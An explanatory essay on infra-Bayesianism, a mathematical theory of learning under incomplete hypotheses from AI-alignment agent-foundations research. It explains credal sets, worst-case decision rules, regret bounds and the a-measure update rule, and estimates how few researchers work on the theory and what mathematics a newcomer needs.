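# Why so few researchers work on infra-Bayesianism

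## What is infra-Bayesianism, and what is it for?

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of how an agent can learn and make decisions when none of its hypotheses fully describes the world. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel set it out in 2020, in a sequence of online posts, as part of Kosoy's research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The theory belongs to agent foundations, the branch of AI safety research that seeks a mathematical account of what agents are and how they reason. It modifies Bayesianism, the standard mathematical account of learning from evidence, to address a weakness in it.

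### Bayesian learning and the realizability assumption

A Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses. Each is a complete description of how the world might behave, giving a probability to every sequence of observations the learner might make. The learner also starts with a prior, a set of weights reflecting how plausible each hypothesis initially seems. After an observation, the learner multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to the observation, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. This shifts weight toward the hypotheses that predicted the observation better. To choose an action, the learner uses the current weights to compute each option's average payoff across all the hypotheses, and takes the option with the highest average.

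This works well if one of the hypotheses is exactly true, an assumption learning theorists call realizability. They say a prior has a "grain of truth" if it gives the true hypothesis any weight, however small. The learner's forecasts will then eventually approach the true probabilities of what it observes, although it may stay wrong about the results of actions it never tries. If the prior has no grain of truth, the forecasts are not guaranteed to become accurate.

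*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Brittany Gelb, 2025) illustrates the failure with coin flips. Suppose a learner believes that the flips are independent and that the coin has a fixed bias, with every bias equally likely at first. After n flips, h of them heads, it gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) on the next flip. If the coin actually alternates between heads and tails, none of the learner's hypotheses is true, but its forecast settles near 1/2, which is about the best that a fixed bias can do. Suppose instead that the coin comes up heads once, then tails twice, then heads four times, then tails eight times, with each run twice as long as the last. At the end of every run, the learner gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that won't come up at all in the next run. More data does not help, because each mistake lasts twice as long as the one before.

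Realizability is implausible outside toy problems. A learner has to compute with its hypotheses, so each of them must be computationally simpler than the learner itself. The real world is not simpler than the learner, because it contains the learner, along with people and machines that may be more complex. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, Kosoy said that Bayesian agents have "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity", which they hold with probability one because all their hypotheses share that property. A perfect self-model also leads to a contradiction, because an agent that had one could look up what it was about to do and then do the opposite.

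*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes how the trouble arises between two players. Alice and Bob know the rules of a game but not each other's strategy, and each assumes that the other's strategy comes from some class H. But a strategy that learns to do well against everything in H may lie outside H, and if Alice plays such a strategy, Bob's assumption about her is false. Finding a general and natural class that contains the strategies that learn to do well against it remains an open problem.

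One reader of Gelb's essay doubted that complexity is always such an obstacle, since a learner can sometimes identify a process that it could never simulate. Suppose an unknown function takes a network and returns either the size of the largest group of points that are all linked to each other, or the size of the largest group with no links at all. Both are intractable to compute in general, but the learner can tell which one the function returns by submitting a single network in which every point is linked to every other. Someone replied under the essay that the example was valid but that such cases are contrived. Nobody is likely to find a set of hypotheses that people can write down, that a machine can feasibly learn, and that includes an exact description of the universe.

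### Credal sets and the worst-case rule

In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis doesn't have to describe everything about the world. Suppose the world is an endless string of bits in which the odd-numbered bits are all zero and the even-numbered bits follow no rule the learner could compute. A Bayesian cannot believe only that the odd bits are zero. The Bayesian could spread credence over many possibilities for the even bits, but the average of many distributions is still one distribution, and it assigns definite probabilities to the even bits too. The infra-Bayesian hypothesis is instead the set of all distributions under which the odd bits are certain to be zero, whatever probabilities those distributions assign to the even bits.

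Such a set is called a credal set, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions. For a single event, it is an interval, such as a chance of rain between 0.3 and 0.45. "Convex" means that if two distributions belong to the set, so does every mixture of them, which is reasonable when the learner can't tell which of the two is right. "Closed" means that the set includes its boundary, so the worst case is a member of the set.

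Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty to which the learner assigns no probabilities. It differs from low confidence. Someone who gives a horse an even chance of winning on thin evidence has still assigned a probability, and can use it to compute an average payoff. Under Knightian uncertainty the agent can't do this, so it needs another way to choose. An infra-Bayesian agent rates each option by its expected payoff under the least favourable distribution in the credal set and picks the option with the highest rating, which is known as the worst-case rule, or maximin. Credal sets and the worst-case rule both predate infra-Bayesianism. Kosoy and Pathak note that Isaac Levi used the term "credal set" for a belief of this form, that Peter Walley built a general theory of imprecise probability around such sets, and that the worst-case rule follows from natural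 axioms about preferences.

Gelb describes a bet that illustrates the rule. Omega, a very good predictor, has two unrelated yes-or-no questions, each with an even chance of "yes", and will ask Bob one of them. Bob can answer or decline. A right answer wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Bob is a Bayesian who reasonably assumes that his answer does not change the truth. Whatever single distribution he holds, he must think one of the two answers to any question is at least 50% likely to be right, so he expects to gain at least five cents and takes the bet. But Omega predicts his answers and asks a question he would get wrong whenever there is one. Bob would get both right only a quarter of the time, so he loses three rounds in four and an average of 47.5 cents a round. Ingrid, the infra-Bayesian, holds a credal set that leaves open how Omega picks the question. Every way of betting loses money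 under some distribution in that set, while declining always earns zero, so Ingrid declines.

It is tempting to conclude that such an agent would fear every conceivable disaster and never get out of bed. That is a misreading. The agent has many hypotheses and, like a Bayesian, a prior that gives each of them a weight. It assumes the worst only within each hypothesis, and it averages across them. If hypothesis i has weight wᵢ and credal set Cᵢ, the value of a plan with payoff U is

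V = Σᵢ wᵢ · min { E_P[U] : P in Cᵢ }.

Suppose that a walk to the shops is worth 10 if nothing goes wrong and 0 if there is an accident, and that staying at home is worth 3. One hypothesis, with weight 0.9, caps the chance of an accident at 1% and specifies nothing else. Another, with weight 0.1, puts no limit on the chance. The walk's worst-case expected value is 9.9 under the first hypothesis and 0 under the second. The weighted average is 8.91, which is more than 3, so the agent goes out. An agent that took the worst case over both hypotheses at once would value the walk at 0 and always stay at home.

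How cautious an infra-Bayesian agent is depends on which uncertainties its designer has it average over and which it
handles by assuming the worst. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small working agent and gave it a repeated choice between two options. The option that usually earned more points also carried a small chance of losing 1,000 points in "risky" worlds, but not in "safe" ones. The infra-Bayesian agent had no estimate of how likely a risky world was and assumed the worst. When 99% of worlds were risky, its catastrophe rate was 4%, the same as that of a comparable Bayesian agent with the correct prior. The same kind of Bayesian agent had a rate of 65% if it started out believing that only 1% of worlds were risky. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent had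 no catastrophes, but in a typical run it scored about 40 points less than the best possible play, compared with 0.4 points less for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior.

### Regret and the robust bandit

The "points given up" in that experiment are an instance of regret, the standard measure of how well an agent learns. Regret is how much less the agent earns than a stated benchmark. Infra-Bayesianism uses an unusual benchmark, and the robust bandit is the simplest setting that shows it. A bandit problem, named after slot machines, is a repeated choice among options with uncertain payoffs. In a robust bandit, each hypothesis specifies the outcomes only in part, by giving every option a credal set. Kosoy introduced the problem, earlier called the "imprecise bandit", in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024).

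Kosoy and Pathak define it as a game against an adversary, who secretly picks the true hypothesis at the start. In each round the learner chooses an option, and the adversary then chooses any distribution from the credal set that the true hypothesis gives to that option. An outcome is drawn at random from this distribution, and the learner sees the outcome and collects the payoff. The adversary may change its choice from round to round.

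Suppose that a win pays 1 and that, under the true hypothesis, option A wins with a chance between 0.6 and 0.8 and option B with a chance between 0.3 and 0.95. The worst-case values are 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B. A player who knew these ranges, but not what the adversary would do within them, could guarantee an average of 0.6 a round by always choosing A, and could guarantee nothing better. Over 100 rounds the benchmark is therefore 60. A learner that earns 55 on average has a regret of 5. In general, if V* is the best worst-case value under the true hypothesis and T is the number of rounds,

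regret = T · V* − expected total payoff.

Kosoy's benchmark doesn't depend on the upper ends of the ranges. The more usual benchmark, which Aryal and colleagues used, is the result of the best option given the actual probabilities. If B had in fact won 95% of the time, that benchmark would have been 95, and the same learner would have had a regret of 40. Kosoy's benchmark is less demanding because a player who knew only the ranges could not have counted on the adversary to choose a probability above the minimum. A learner can even beat Kosoy's benchmark, in which case its regret is negative.

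With only one hypothesis there would be nothing to learn, so the example needs a second one with the ranges swapped, in which A wins between 30% and 95% of the time and B between 60% and 80%. The benchmark is 60 either way, but the learner does not know which option is the dependable one. If it begins with A, it has no reason to switch as long as A wins at least 60% of the time, even if the second hypothesis is true and the adversary is letting A win more often than it has to. If A starts to win only 30% of the time, it soon loses too often for the first hypothesis to explain, and the learner switches to B. Over about 17 rounds, winning 30% of the time instead of 60% means about 5 fewer wins, which is one way to arrive at the regret in the example. The learner may never find out which hypothesis is true, and it does not need to as long as not knowing doesn't bring its total below the benchmark.

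Theorists try to prove that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, whichever hypothesis is true, so that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. For a large class of robust bandits, Kosoy found a learner whose regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so a hundred times as many rounds bring only about ten times the regret.

### Where the theory came from and what it is for

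Kosoy had worked with partial hypotheses for some years before 2020. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) used convex sets of distributions, called "incomplete models", to predict a sequence of observations. If the world satisfies one of the incomplete models on the forecaster's list, the forecasts converge to that model, however complicated the world is otherwise. The forecaster only made predictions and took no actions. Appel, who posts as "Diffractor", thought that Kosoy's scattered posts on incomplete models deserved a short write-up. According to the *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), the mathematics did not work as it stood, Kosoy found a more general construction that did, and after five months the two had a sequence of posts. The sequence replaced credal sets with more general objects, infradistributions, because these have an update rule under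 which the agent does not abandon its earlier plans. Kosoy told AXRP that the main novelty was to connect imprecise probability with the theory of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards.

Infra-Bayesianism is one part of a larger programme, the learning-theoretic agenda. Kosoy notes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) that people often conflate the two. The programme aims at a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. It starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal Bayesian agent that considers every computable world, favours the simple ones and plans perfectly. Kosoy lists AIXI's shortcomings. It needs unlimited computing power. Nothing guarantees that it does well in any particular world, partly because some mistakes are irreversible and partly because the true world may not be among its hypotheses. Its goals can concern only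 what it directly observes, whereas people also care about things they don't observe, such as how many strangers have malaria. Infra-Bayesianism mainly addresses the problem that the true world may not be among the agent's hypotheses.

For alignment, the hope is to prove within a mathematical model that a particular AI design is aligned. Kosoy compares this to computer security, where a provably secure protocol does not stop anyone from using a birthday as a password. A proof would reduce the problem to whether its assumptions hold in the real system. Kosoy also expects theory to help researchers judge whether experimental results will carry over to larger or differently built systems, and to give them concepts to reason with, much as "heat" and "entropy" help an engine designer even without calculations. Realizability matters because the AI would be part of the world it was modelling, might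 modify itself, and would deal with people and other AI systems. A proof that assumed the AI had a complete model of such a world would not apply to the AI.

The same reasoning covers agents that face a predictor, as in Newcomb's problem, where a box holds a large prize only if the predictor expected the player to leave a second, smaller prize behind. Kosoy treats this as a special case of non-realizability, because an agent cannot have a complete model of something that can predict it. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel extend the theory to agents that must locate themselves within the physical universe, using hypotheses that cover both physical states and the computations the universe carries out. Kosoy's most concrete proposal for an aligned AI, which was still informal in 2023, builds on that extension.

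## How many people work on it, and who are they?

Three people appear to hold research positions that include work on infra-Bayesianism. About 26 people, including those three, have published something substantial on it since 2020. Both figures depend on the criteria used. The first covers anyone whose papers or online profile since 2025 show a position at an organisation that works on the theory. The second covers anyone who has written or co-written a research paper that develops or applies it, or a post about it that takes at least ten minutes to read. Interviews, contest notices, questions and short comments don't qualify. Neither figure includes the researchers who study closely related ideas under other names. There are many more of them, but nobody seems to have counted them.

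### The people with research posts

Kosoy, Appel and Vinayak Pathak all belong to the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), a small organisation devoted to Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda. Kosoy leads its research. Kosoy's profile on LessWrong, the discussion forum that carries most of the writing on infra-Bayesianism, also lists positions as director of AI research at ALTER, an Israeli charity, and as a PhD student in Shay Moran's group at the Technion. The doctoral research and the CORAL research are the same work. Appel gave CORAL as an affiliation in June 2025, and Pathak did so in October 2026. Kosoy's undated funding application, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, describes a team of two, Kosoy and Appel, that wanted a third researcher. Pathak may have filled that position.

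Pathak came from mainstream learning theory. ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, lists six papers by Pathak between 2020 and 2026. Four are about learning that still works when someone deliberately alters the inputs, one is about setting prices in a market, and one is about the inner workings of small language models.

These three probably do less than three full-time jobs' worth of work on infra-Bayesianism. Kosoy's application lists three main research areas for CORAL: how learners exploit patterns built out of simpler patterns, how agents reason about their own thinking, and how several agents interact. It mentions infra-Bayesianism only under the last. We also can't tell from an affiliation how many hours someone works, and the evidence for Appel is more than a year old.

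### What they have proved

Kosoy wrote or co-wrote all six main theoretical works; Appel co-wrote three and Pathak one. The first two, the 2020 sequence and *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), were forum posts by Kosoy and Appel. The later four are academic papers on the narrower question of how well an agent can learn when its hypotheses are incomplete.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* was Kosoy's master's thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and a journal published a version in 2025. Its learning algorithm assumes that each option is as good as the evidence allows and tries the one that looks best under that assumption. It loses nothing if the assumption is right, and otherwise the worse result rules out some hypotheses, which can't happen too often.

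*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extended this from bandits to a much wider range of problems, including reinforcement learning. It adapted a measure of difficulty that other learning theorists had devised for ordinary hypotheses. Suppose several hypotheses would produce almost the same observations, so the agent can't tell them apart by acting. The measure is roughly the smallest regret the agent can guarantee across all of them. If it is small, the agent can always act so that it either does well or learns something.

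A credal set that puts the chance of a win anywhere between 20% and 90% can imitate one that puts it between 40% and 50%, but not the reverse. Appel and Kosoy rebuilt the measure to account for this asymmetry. Their upper and lower bounds on regret don't match, but they are close enough to determine which sets of hypotheses an agent can learn with regret below T raised to some fixed power less than 1. In one kind of reinforcement learning, where the agent plays many separate episodes, they reduced the growth of regret from T^(2/3) to √T. Over a million episodes, that is a drop from 10,000 to 1,000, ignoring the other factors in the bounds. However, their method may take far too long to compute.

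Kosoy's *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025) uses no probabilities. The learner predicts a set of possible next observations, and the true hypothesis also allows a set. A prediction fails if the actual observation falls outside it, or if it includes something that the true hypothesis forbids. Kosoy's example is a program that compresses a file without knowing what language the file is in. If the file is in Python and begins with "2=", the next symbol has to be another equals sign, but after "2==" many symbols could follow. Kosoy proved that, for every class of hypotheses, the best learner's worst-case number of mistakes over N rounds stays below a constant, grows roughly with √N, or grows in proportion to N. The √N case doesn't occur in the corresponding classical theory, in which each hypothesis allows only one answer.

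In the newest result, from October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak described a case in which a computer can work out a learner's choices in a reasonable time. Kosoy's thesis had shown that a learner could have low regret, but not that its choices could be computed this quickly. In the new case, options and outcomes are points inside balls, and the payoff depends linearly on both. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the chosen option to the average outcome. The equations restrict that average to a slice of the outcome ball, and the adversary can choose any point in that slice as the average.

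Their learner keeps a region containing the combinations of option and average outcome that it treats as possible. The region starts very small, so it includes few bad outcomes and the learner tends to overrate its options. The learner picks the option whose worst case within the region is best, plays it repeatedly and tracks the average outcome. While the average stays inside the region, the payoff is about as good as predicted, so the learner loses little. Once the average falls clearly outside, the learner stretches the region to include it and chooses again. Each stretch multiplies the region's volume by at least a fixed factor, and the volume has a limit, so there are only about log T stretches. Total regret grows with √T, apart from logarithmic factors.

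Picking the option is the difficult step, because the learner has to find the worst outcome for each of infinitely many options and compare them. Kosoy and Pathak used duality, a standard technique, to turn this into a single maximisation. An existing algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

This no longer holds if the setting changes slightly. If the outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball, the problem becomes NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve in polynomial time. A simplex is the set of all ways to divide probability among finitely many outcomes, so the hard cases are not unusual. Finding the best option is NP-hard even if the learner already knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which finding the best option is easy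 but learning is still hard. These results are discouraging for anyone who hopes to run infra-Bayesian agents on real problems, although they leave open which other special cases might be tractable.

The paper's named authors didn't do all of the work. Kosoy and Pathak proved the hardness results and a T^(2/3) bound mostly by themselves. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra then improved the bound to √T, working from their notes.

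### Everyone else who has published

LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* page lists 69 posts from August 2020 to December 2025 and gives an author for 60 of them. Four people wrote more than half of those 60: Appel (12), Brittany Gelb (9), Kosoy (7) and David Matolcsi (4). Several of the posts are proof appendices, and a few have little to do with the theory.

Ten people on the list pass the ten-minute test with a post whose title mentions the theory or one of its concepts. They are Appel, Kosoy, Gelb, Matolcsi, Marcus Ogren, Thomas Larsen, and four people who post as Yegreg, hannagabor, adamShimi and Lorxus. (The post by Lorxus is short but links to a document of about 12,000 words.) Some of the ten explained the theory, while others criticised or extended it. Yegreg, for instance, applied physicalism to quantum mechanics. Pathak brings the total to eleven. Aryal and fourteen colleagues, who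 came together through a training programme and wrote up the 2026 experiments, bring it to 26. Someone who uses a pseudonym on the forum could be counted twice.

Few of these people stayed with the subject. Among the eight forum authors other than Kosoy and Appel, only Yegreg has posts on the list from more than one calendar year, and only Gelb and Ogren have any from 2025. The figure of 26 therefore includes everyone who has ever published at some length, and the number active in any one year is much smaller.

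The count also leaves people out. Nine posts on the page show no author, apparently because several people wrote them. They include a set of exercises, a series of videos and a post on infra-Bayesian logic, whose authors might well belong in the total. The count excludes posts from 2026. It also misses anyone who worked on the theory part-time without publishing, or who studied it for months and gave up, because such people leave no public trace. Even if every named author of a relevant post qualified, including a podcast host and the organiser of a contest, the total would be only about 40.

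Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that there were about 600 full-time-equivalent technical AI safety researchers in September 2025. McAleese listed 70 organisations, 67 of them still active, and estimated the staff of each from its team page, LinkedIn and published research, but described the final figures as intuitive guesses. The figure for CORAL was two, or about one researcher in 300. The other active organisations that McAleese classed as agent foundations had six between them, so CORAL made up a quarter of that group.

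The true total is probably higher than 600. One reader noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years had gone up with each revision, and inferred that the current number might be 50% to 100% higher than estimated. With 900 to 1,200 researchers, CORAL's share would be between one in 450 and one in 600. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) counted much more broadly, using keywords and a language model to identify conference papers on AI safety or AI ethics, and found 20,690 authors. Because this counts authors rather than jobs, the comparable figure is 26 authors.

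### The same ideas under other names

The titles of Kosoy's four academic papers since 2024 use "imprecise", "robust" or "ambiguous" instead of "infra-Bayesian". The older term still appears on LessWrong, where the thesis was announced as "Linear infra-Bayesian Bandits" and the paper with Appel as "Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory". Since even the people at the centre of the field leave its name out of their papers' titles, searching for the name is a poor way to count researchers with similar ideas.

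Robust reinforcement learning is one neighbouring field. Aryal and colleagues trace it to work from 2005 on agents that plan for the least favourable of several models. Researchers usually start from one central model, assume that the truth lies within some distance of it, and let the agent practise on that model. For example, an engineer might train a robot in simulation before sending it into a real building. Appel and Kosoy don't assume that a simulation is available, so their agent has to learn from the world itself while the adversary is already making choices.

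A few researchers have come closer than that. In 2020, the year the theory appeared, Tian and colleagues in effect proved a regret bound for an infra-Bayesian problem while working on something else. They studied an agent that learns by playing against others, and showed that its regret relative to the best action in hindsight can grow exponentially with the length of an episode. They then proved a T^(2/3) bound using the worst-case value as the benchmark, as Kosoy does. Appel and Kosoy treat this setting as a special case of their own, because an unknown opponent can play the part of the adversary who picks from a credal set, and they improved the bound to √T.

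The same convergence continues. Kosoy and Pathak point to a 2026 paper by Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David in which each hypothesis allows several correct answers and the learner only has to give one of them. They regard this as the same idea as the robust bandit in a different setting. Kosoy is a student in the group of Shay Moran, who had earlier worked with three colleagues on hypotheses that make no prediction in some cases. Kosoy treats such hypotheses as a simple special case of ambiguous online learning and uses one of the four researchers' tools in a proof.

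Credal sets themselves are widely used. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) describes systems that train several models on the same data and treat the spread of their predictions as a credal set, which indicates how far to trust a prediction. The bibliography of *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) includes work on "credal learning theory", a 2026 conference paper on making decisions with credal sets, and the proceedings of the tenth international symposium on imprecise probability, so the field is not tiny. But most of this work concerns prediction from a fixed dataset and doesn't study agents that act, learn and face an adversary.

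A learning theorist could spend years on nearly the same bandit and reinforcement learning problems without meeting the word "infra-Bayesianism". The older and more ambitious parts of the theory are more isolated from outside research. Aryal and colleagues note that the theory's basic object, the a-measure, is more than a probability distribution because it also includes a constant that records value already settled by past observations. Neither they nor Kosoy and Pathak mention any outside group that works with infradistributions, the sets built from a-measures. The few follow-ups to physicalism, including those by Ogren and Yegreg, were also forum posts.

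## How much mathematics does a newcomer need?

The parts of infra-Bayesianism that outside researchers have not worked on are also the hardest to read. Proving general theorems about infradistributions requires analysis that mathematics students learn late in a degree. The recent work on bandits requires much less, and anyone who can multiply fractions can follow a small example of how an infra-Bayesian agent updates its beliefs.

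### Two lists of prerequisites

Kosoy published a self-study reading list after more and more people asked for one. It covers the whole learning-theoretic agenda and includes several research papers and about sixteen books, many of which Kosoy recommends only in part. Kosoy had previously sent it only to individuals, because some entries might not be the best sources on their topics and Kosoy had not read all of them from cover to cover. Kosoy still uses the list with newcomers.

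Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how long it takes to study everything on the list. The last column below is a rough guess at how many one-semester university courses would cover the same material.

| Subject | On the list | Courses (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis, probability and information theory | 3 books | 2 |
| Computational complexity, lambda calculus and automata | 3 books | 2 |
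| Game theory and category theory | 2 books | 2 |
| Learning theory, bandits and online prediction | 4 books | 2 |
| Planning and reinforcement learning | 3 books, 6 papers | 2 |
| Universal AI and decision theory | 1 book, 1 paper | 1 |

If each course takes 150 hours, eleven courses take 1,650 hours, or nine to ten months of full-time study. Most people would already know some of the material. Parts of the list also seem to be meant for other work in the agenda. For example, lambda calculus, a formal model of computation, has little to do with infradistributions.

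Abram Demski, in *[Closed] Job Offering*, gave a shorter list. Demski, an agent foundations researcher, was looking for someone to explain infra-Bayesianism from the ground up. Applicants had to be able to fully understand the mathematics, which Demski described as mainly topology, functional analysis, measure theory and convex analysis. Knowledge of reinforcement learning theory was a bonus.

By the same rough measure, those four subjects amount to four courses, or 15 weeks of full-time study, for someone who already knows calculus and linear algebra and can write proofs. Someone who also had to learn those prerequisites might need about six months. Neither figure includes time spent on the theory itself.

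### What the mathematics is for

Infra-Bayesianism uses measure theory because its hypotheses describe entire histories, which are endless sequences of actions and observations. If an agent can make even two different observations, there are too many possible histories to list, and a hypothesis may give every one of them a probability of zero. For example, if someone tosses a fair coin forever, each particular sequence of heads and tails has probability zero, yet the chance that the sequence starts with heads is 1/2. Measure theory avoids this problem by assigning probabilities to sets of histories, such as all those that start with heads.

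Topology, the study of continuity and limits in very general settings, helps to prove that a best plan exists, which isn't always the case. For example, if you can name any number below 1 and receive that amount, you have no best choice, because you could always have named a higher number below 1. In *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, Gelb proves that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent with finitely many actions and observations has a best policy, where a policy is a rule that picks an action after each possible history.

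Gelb's proof first shows that the set of all policies is compact, which guarantees that any continuous function on the set reaches a minimum. It then shows that the agent's expected loss is continuous, essentially because losses in the distant future count for very little. Even in this simple setting, the proof relies on Tychonoff's theorem, which students usually meet in a topology course. An infra-Bayesian agent needs a worst distribution for each policy as well as a best policy, so the question of whether an optimum exists comes up twice.

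Functional analysis and convex analysis connect two ways of describing a belief, one as a set of probability distributions and the other as a rule that gives the worst-case expected value of any bet. Suppose an agent thinks the chance of rain is between 0.3 and 0.45. A bet that pays 1 if it rains then has a worst-case expected value of 0.3, and a bet that pays 1 if it stays dry has a worst-case expected value of 0.55. These two values are enough to recover the interval, since its lower end is 0.3 and its upper end is 1 − 0.55 = 0.45.

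The two values would not change if the agent had ruled out every chance between 0.35 and 0.4. Such a gap can't be detected from the values of bets, so the theory uses convex sets, which have no gaps. The set and the rule then carry the same information, by a result from convex analysis. Functional analysis is needed to extend this result to bets on an infinite history, where the payoffs form a space with infinitely many dimensions. Kosoy and Appel can then prove each theorem using whichever description makes it easier.

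### An urn that defeats the obvious update rule

The special difficulty of infra-Bayesianism appears when the agent learns something. A Bayesian updates one distribution, but an agent with a credal set can't simply update each distribution in the set separately. A commenter under Demski's advertisement gave this warning but had forgotten the reason. An example with coloured balls shows why.

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. An agent must choose between two bets on the color of one drawn ball, each of which pays 1 if it wins. "Black or yellow" has a 2/3 chance of winning, whatever the proportion. "Red or yellow" has only a 1/3 chance if there are no yellow balls, which is its worst case. An agent that follows the worst-case rule therefore chooses "black or yellow".

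After the draw, the agent learns that the ball is not yellow and may switch to the other bet. It now wins with "black or yellow" only if the ball is black, and with "red or yellow" only if the ball is red. Suppose it updates each distribution separately. If the urn had 60 black balls and no yellow ones, the chance of red is still 1/3. If the urn had no black balls, the ball is certainly red. The lowest possible chance of winning is therefore 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so the agent switches to "red or yellow".

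The agent has abandoned its plan for no good reason. It knew in advance that it might hear "not yellow", and its original choice already allowed for that. Since it will always switch when the ball isn't yellow, and either bet wins when the ball is yellow, the agent has in effect chosen "red or yellow" from the start. It has given up a guaranteed 2/3 chance of winning for a guarantee of only 1/3.

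An agent is dynamically consistent if it still prefers its plan after making an observation that the plan covers. Bayesian agents have this property, but agents that update each distribution in a credal set separately do not. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) demonstrates the same reversal with an urn of 120 balls. Both examples are variants of a puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961 to show that people tend to prefer bets with known odds.

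### The repair

Separate updating loses two pieces of information. The chance of "not yellow" was only 1/3 for an urn without black balls but 1 for an urn without yellow balls, yet after the update the agent treats both urns alike. The agent also ignores the possibility of drawing a yellow ball, which gave a bet on "black or yellow" a 2/3 chance of winning in the urn without black balls, and only for that reason does the bet now look worthless there.

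Kosoy and Appel keep both pieces of information by attaching two numbers to each distribution. The scale records how likely the distribution made everything the agent has observed. The constant records the value that the agent's plan would have earned in the branches that the observations have ruled out. A distribution with these two numbers is an a-measure, short for "affine measure". If μ is the distribution, λ the scale and c the constant, a payoff f has the value

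λ · E_μ[f] + c.

The table applies this to the two extreme urns after the agent hears "not yellow".

| Urn | Scale | Chance of red, black | Constant | Value of staying with black | Value of switching to red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 black, 0 yellow | 1 | 1/3, 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 0 black, 60 yellow | 1/3 | 1, 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

In the second row, for instance, black can no longer win, but the constant still includes the 2/3 chance of a yellow ball, so the value is (1/3 × 0) + 2/3 = 2/3. The worst case is 2/3 for black and 1/3 for red, as before the draw, so the agent keeps its bet. The table can omit other urns because their values always lie between those of the two extremes. With 30 black and 30 yellow balls, for example, both bets are worth 2/3.

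The general update rule takes the same steps. For each a-measure, the agent keeps the part of the distribution that fits the observation, reduces the scale to match, and adds to the constant whatever its plan would have earned, on average, in the branches it has ruled out. It then adjusts all the values so that a guaranteed payoff of 0 is worth 0 and a guaranteed payoff of 1 is worth 1. The urn's values already meet this condition, and the adjustment never changes which option ranks highest.

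An infradistribution is a closed convex set of a-measures that satisfies this condition, together with some technical requirements. The technical requirements mostly ensure that any two different infradistributions assign different values to at least one payoff. A credal set is the special case in which every scale is 1 and every constant is 0.

### Whether the repair is right

The repair has the odd consequence that the agent's choice depends on what a yellow ball would have paid, even when it knows that the ball isn't yellow. Suppose that yellow loses instead of winning, so that the agent bets on red or on black. Before the draw, red has a worst case of 1/3 and black has a worst case of 0, so the agent chooses red. When it hears "not yellow", all the constants are 0 and it still prefers red. In the original example, it preferred black after the same news about the same urn.

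Some decision theorists reject this. In *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, Pires (2002) assumes that only outcomes that are still possible should affect a preference. Pires derives from this and other axioms that each distribution should be updated separately, and also argues that a cautious agent should not discard a distribution until it is sure the distribution is wrong.

An agent with a credal set can't always have both properties. In the urn, its preferences before the draw depend on what yellow pays, so after the news it must either let yellow's payoff influence it or sometimes go back on its plan. One reader of the original sequence preferred the second option and asked why the agent should listen to its past self at all. Kosoy replied that one could ask a Bayesian the same question. In learning theory, regret measures an agent's performance from the beginning, so an agent that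 is supposed to keep its regret low has good reason to stay consistent with the beliefs it had then. This argument is strong for an engineer who wants a guarantee about the whole run, but weaker for someone who wants to describe how people reason.

In a comment under Demski's advertisement, Kosoy credited the rule to Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (1993). That paper describes beliefs through preferences among actions rather than a-measures, but its result is equivalent. As Pires explains the approach, the agent fixes a payoff for the case where the observed event didn't happen, then works out which bet it would have preferred in advance with that payoff attached. The infra-Bayesian rule uses the payoff that the agent's own plan would have brought in that case.

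Gilboa and Schmeidler favoured a different choice, the best possible prize, which means keeping only the distributions that made the observation most likely. In the urn, the agent would keep only the distribution for 60 black balls and would prefer black. That agrees with its plan if yellow wins, since yellow then pays the best prize. If yellow loses, the agent had planned to bet on red, so preferring black reverses its plan. This explains how Kosoy can find the right rule in Gilboa and Schmeidler's paper while Hanany and Klibanoff list the version Gilboa and Schmeidler favoured among those that fail.

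An agent can also stay consistent without a-measures. Hanany and Klibanoff's agent uses ordinary distributions but updates only some of them, depending on the bets available. They show that once a third bet is on offer, the agent may need one updated set if yellow wins and a completely different one if yellow loses, so it has to select its distributions again for each decision problem. An infra-Bayesian agent keeps all of its distributions but has to keep track of the extra numbers.

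### How much of this generality is necessary?

One reader, who knew some linear algebra but no measure theory, asked whether the heavy mathematics was needed. The reader was tempted to think of infra-Bayesianism as keeping a convex set of distributions, removing any that turn out to be impossible, and choosing by the minimum expected value, but suspected that this was wrong and didn't know why. The description is accurate up to the first observation. After that, it leaves out the scales and the constants, and the urn example shows what goes wrong without them. A newcomer can understand both points without knowing any topology.

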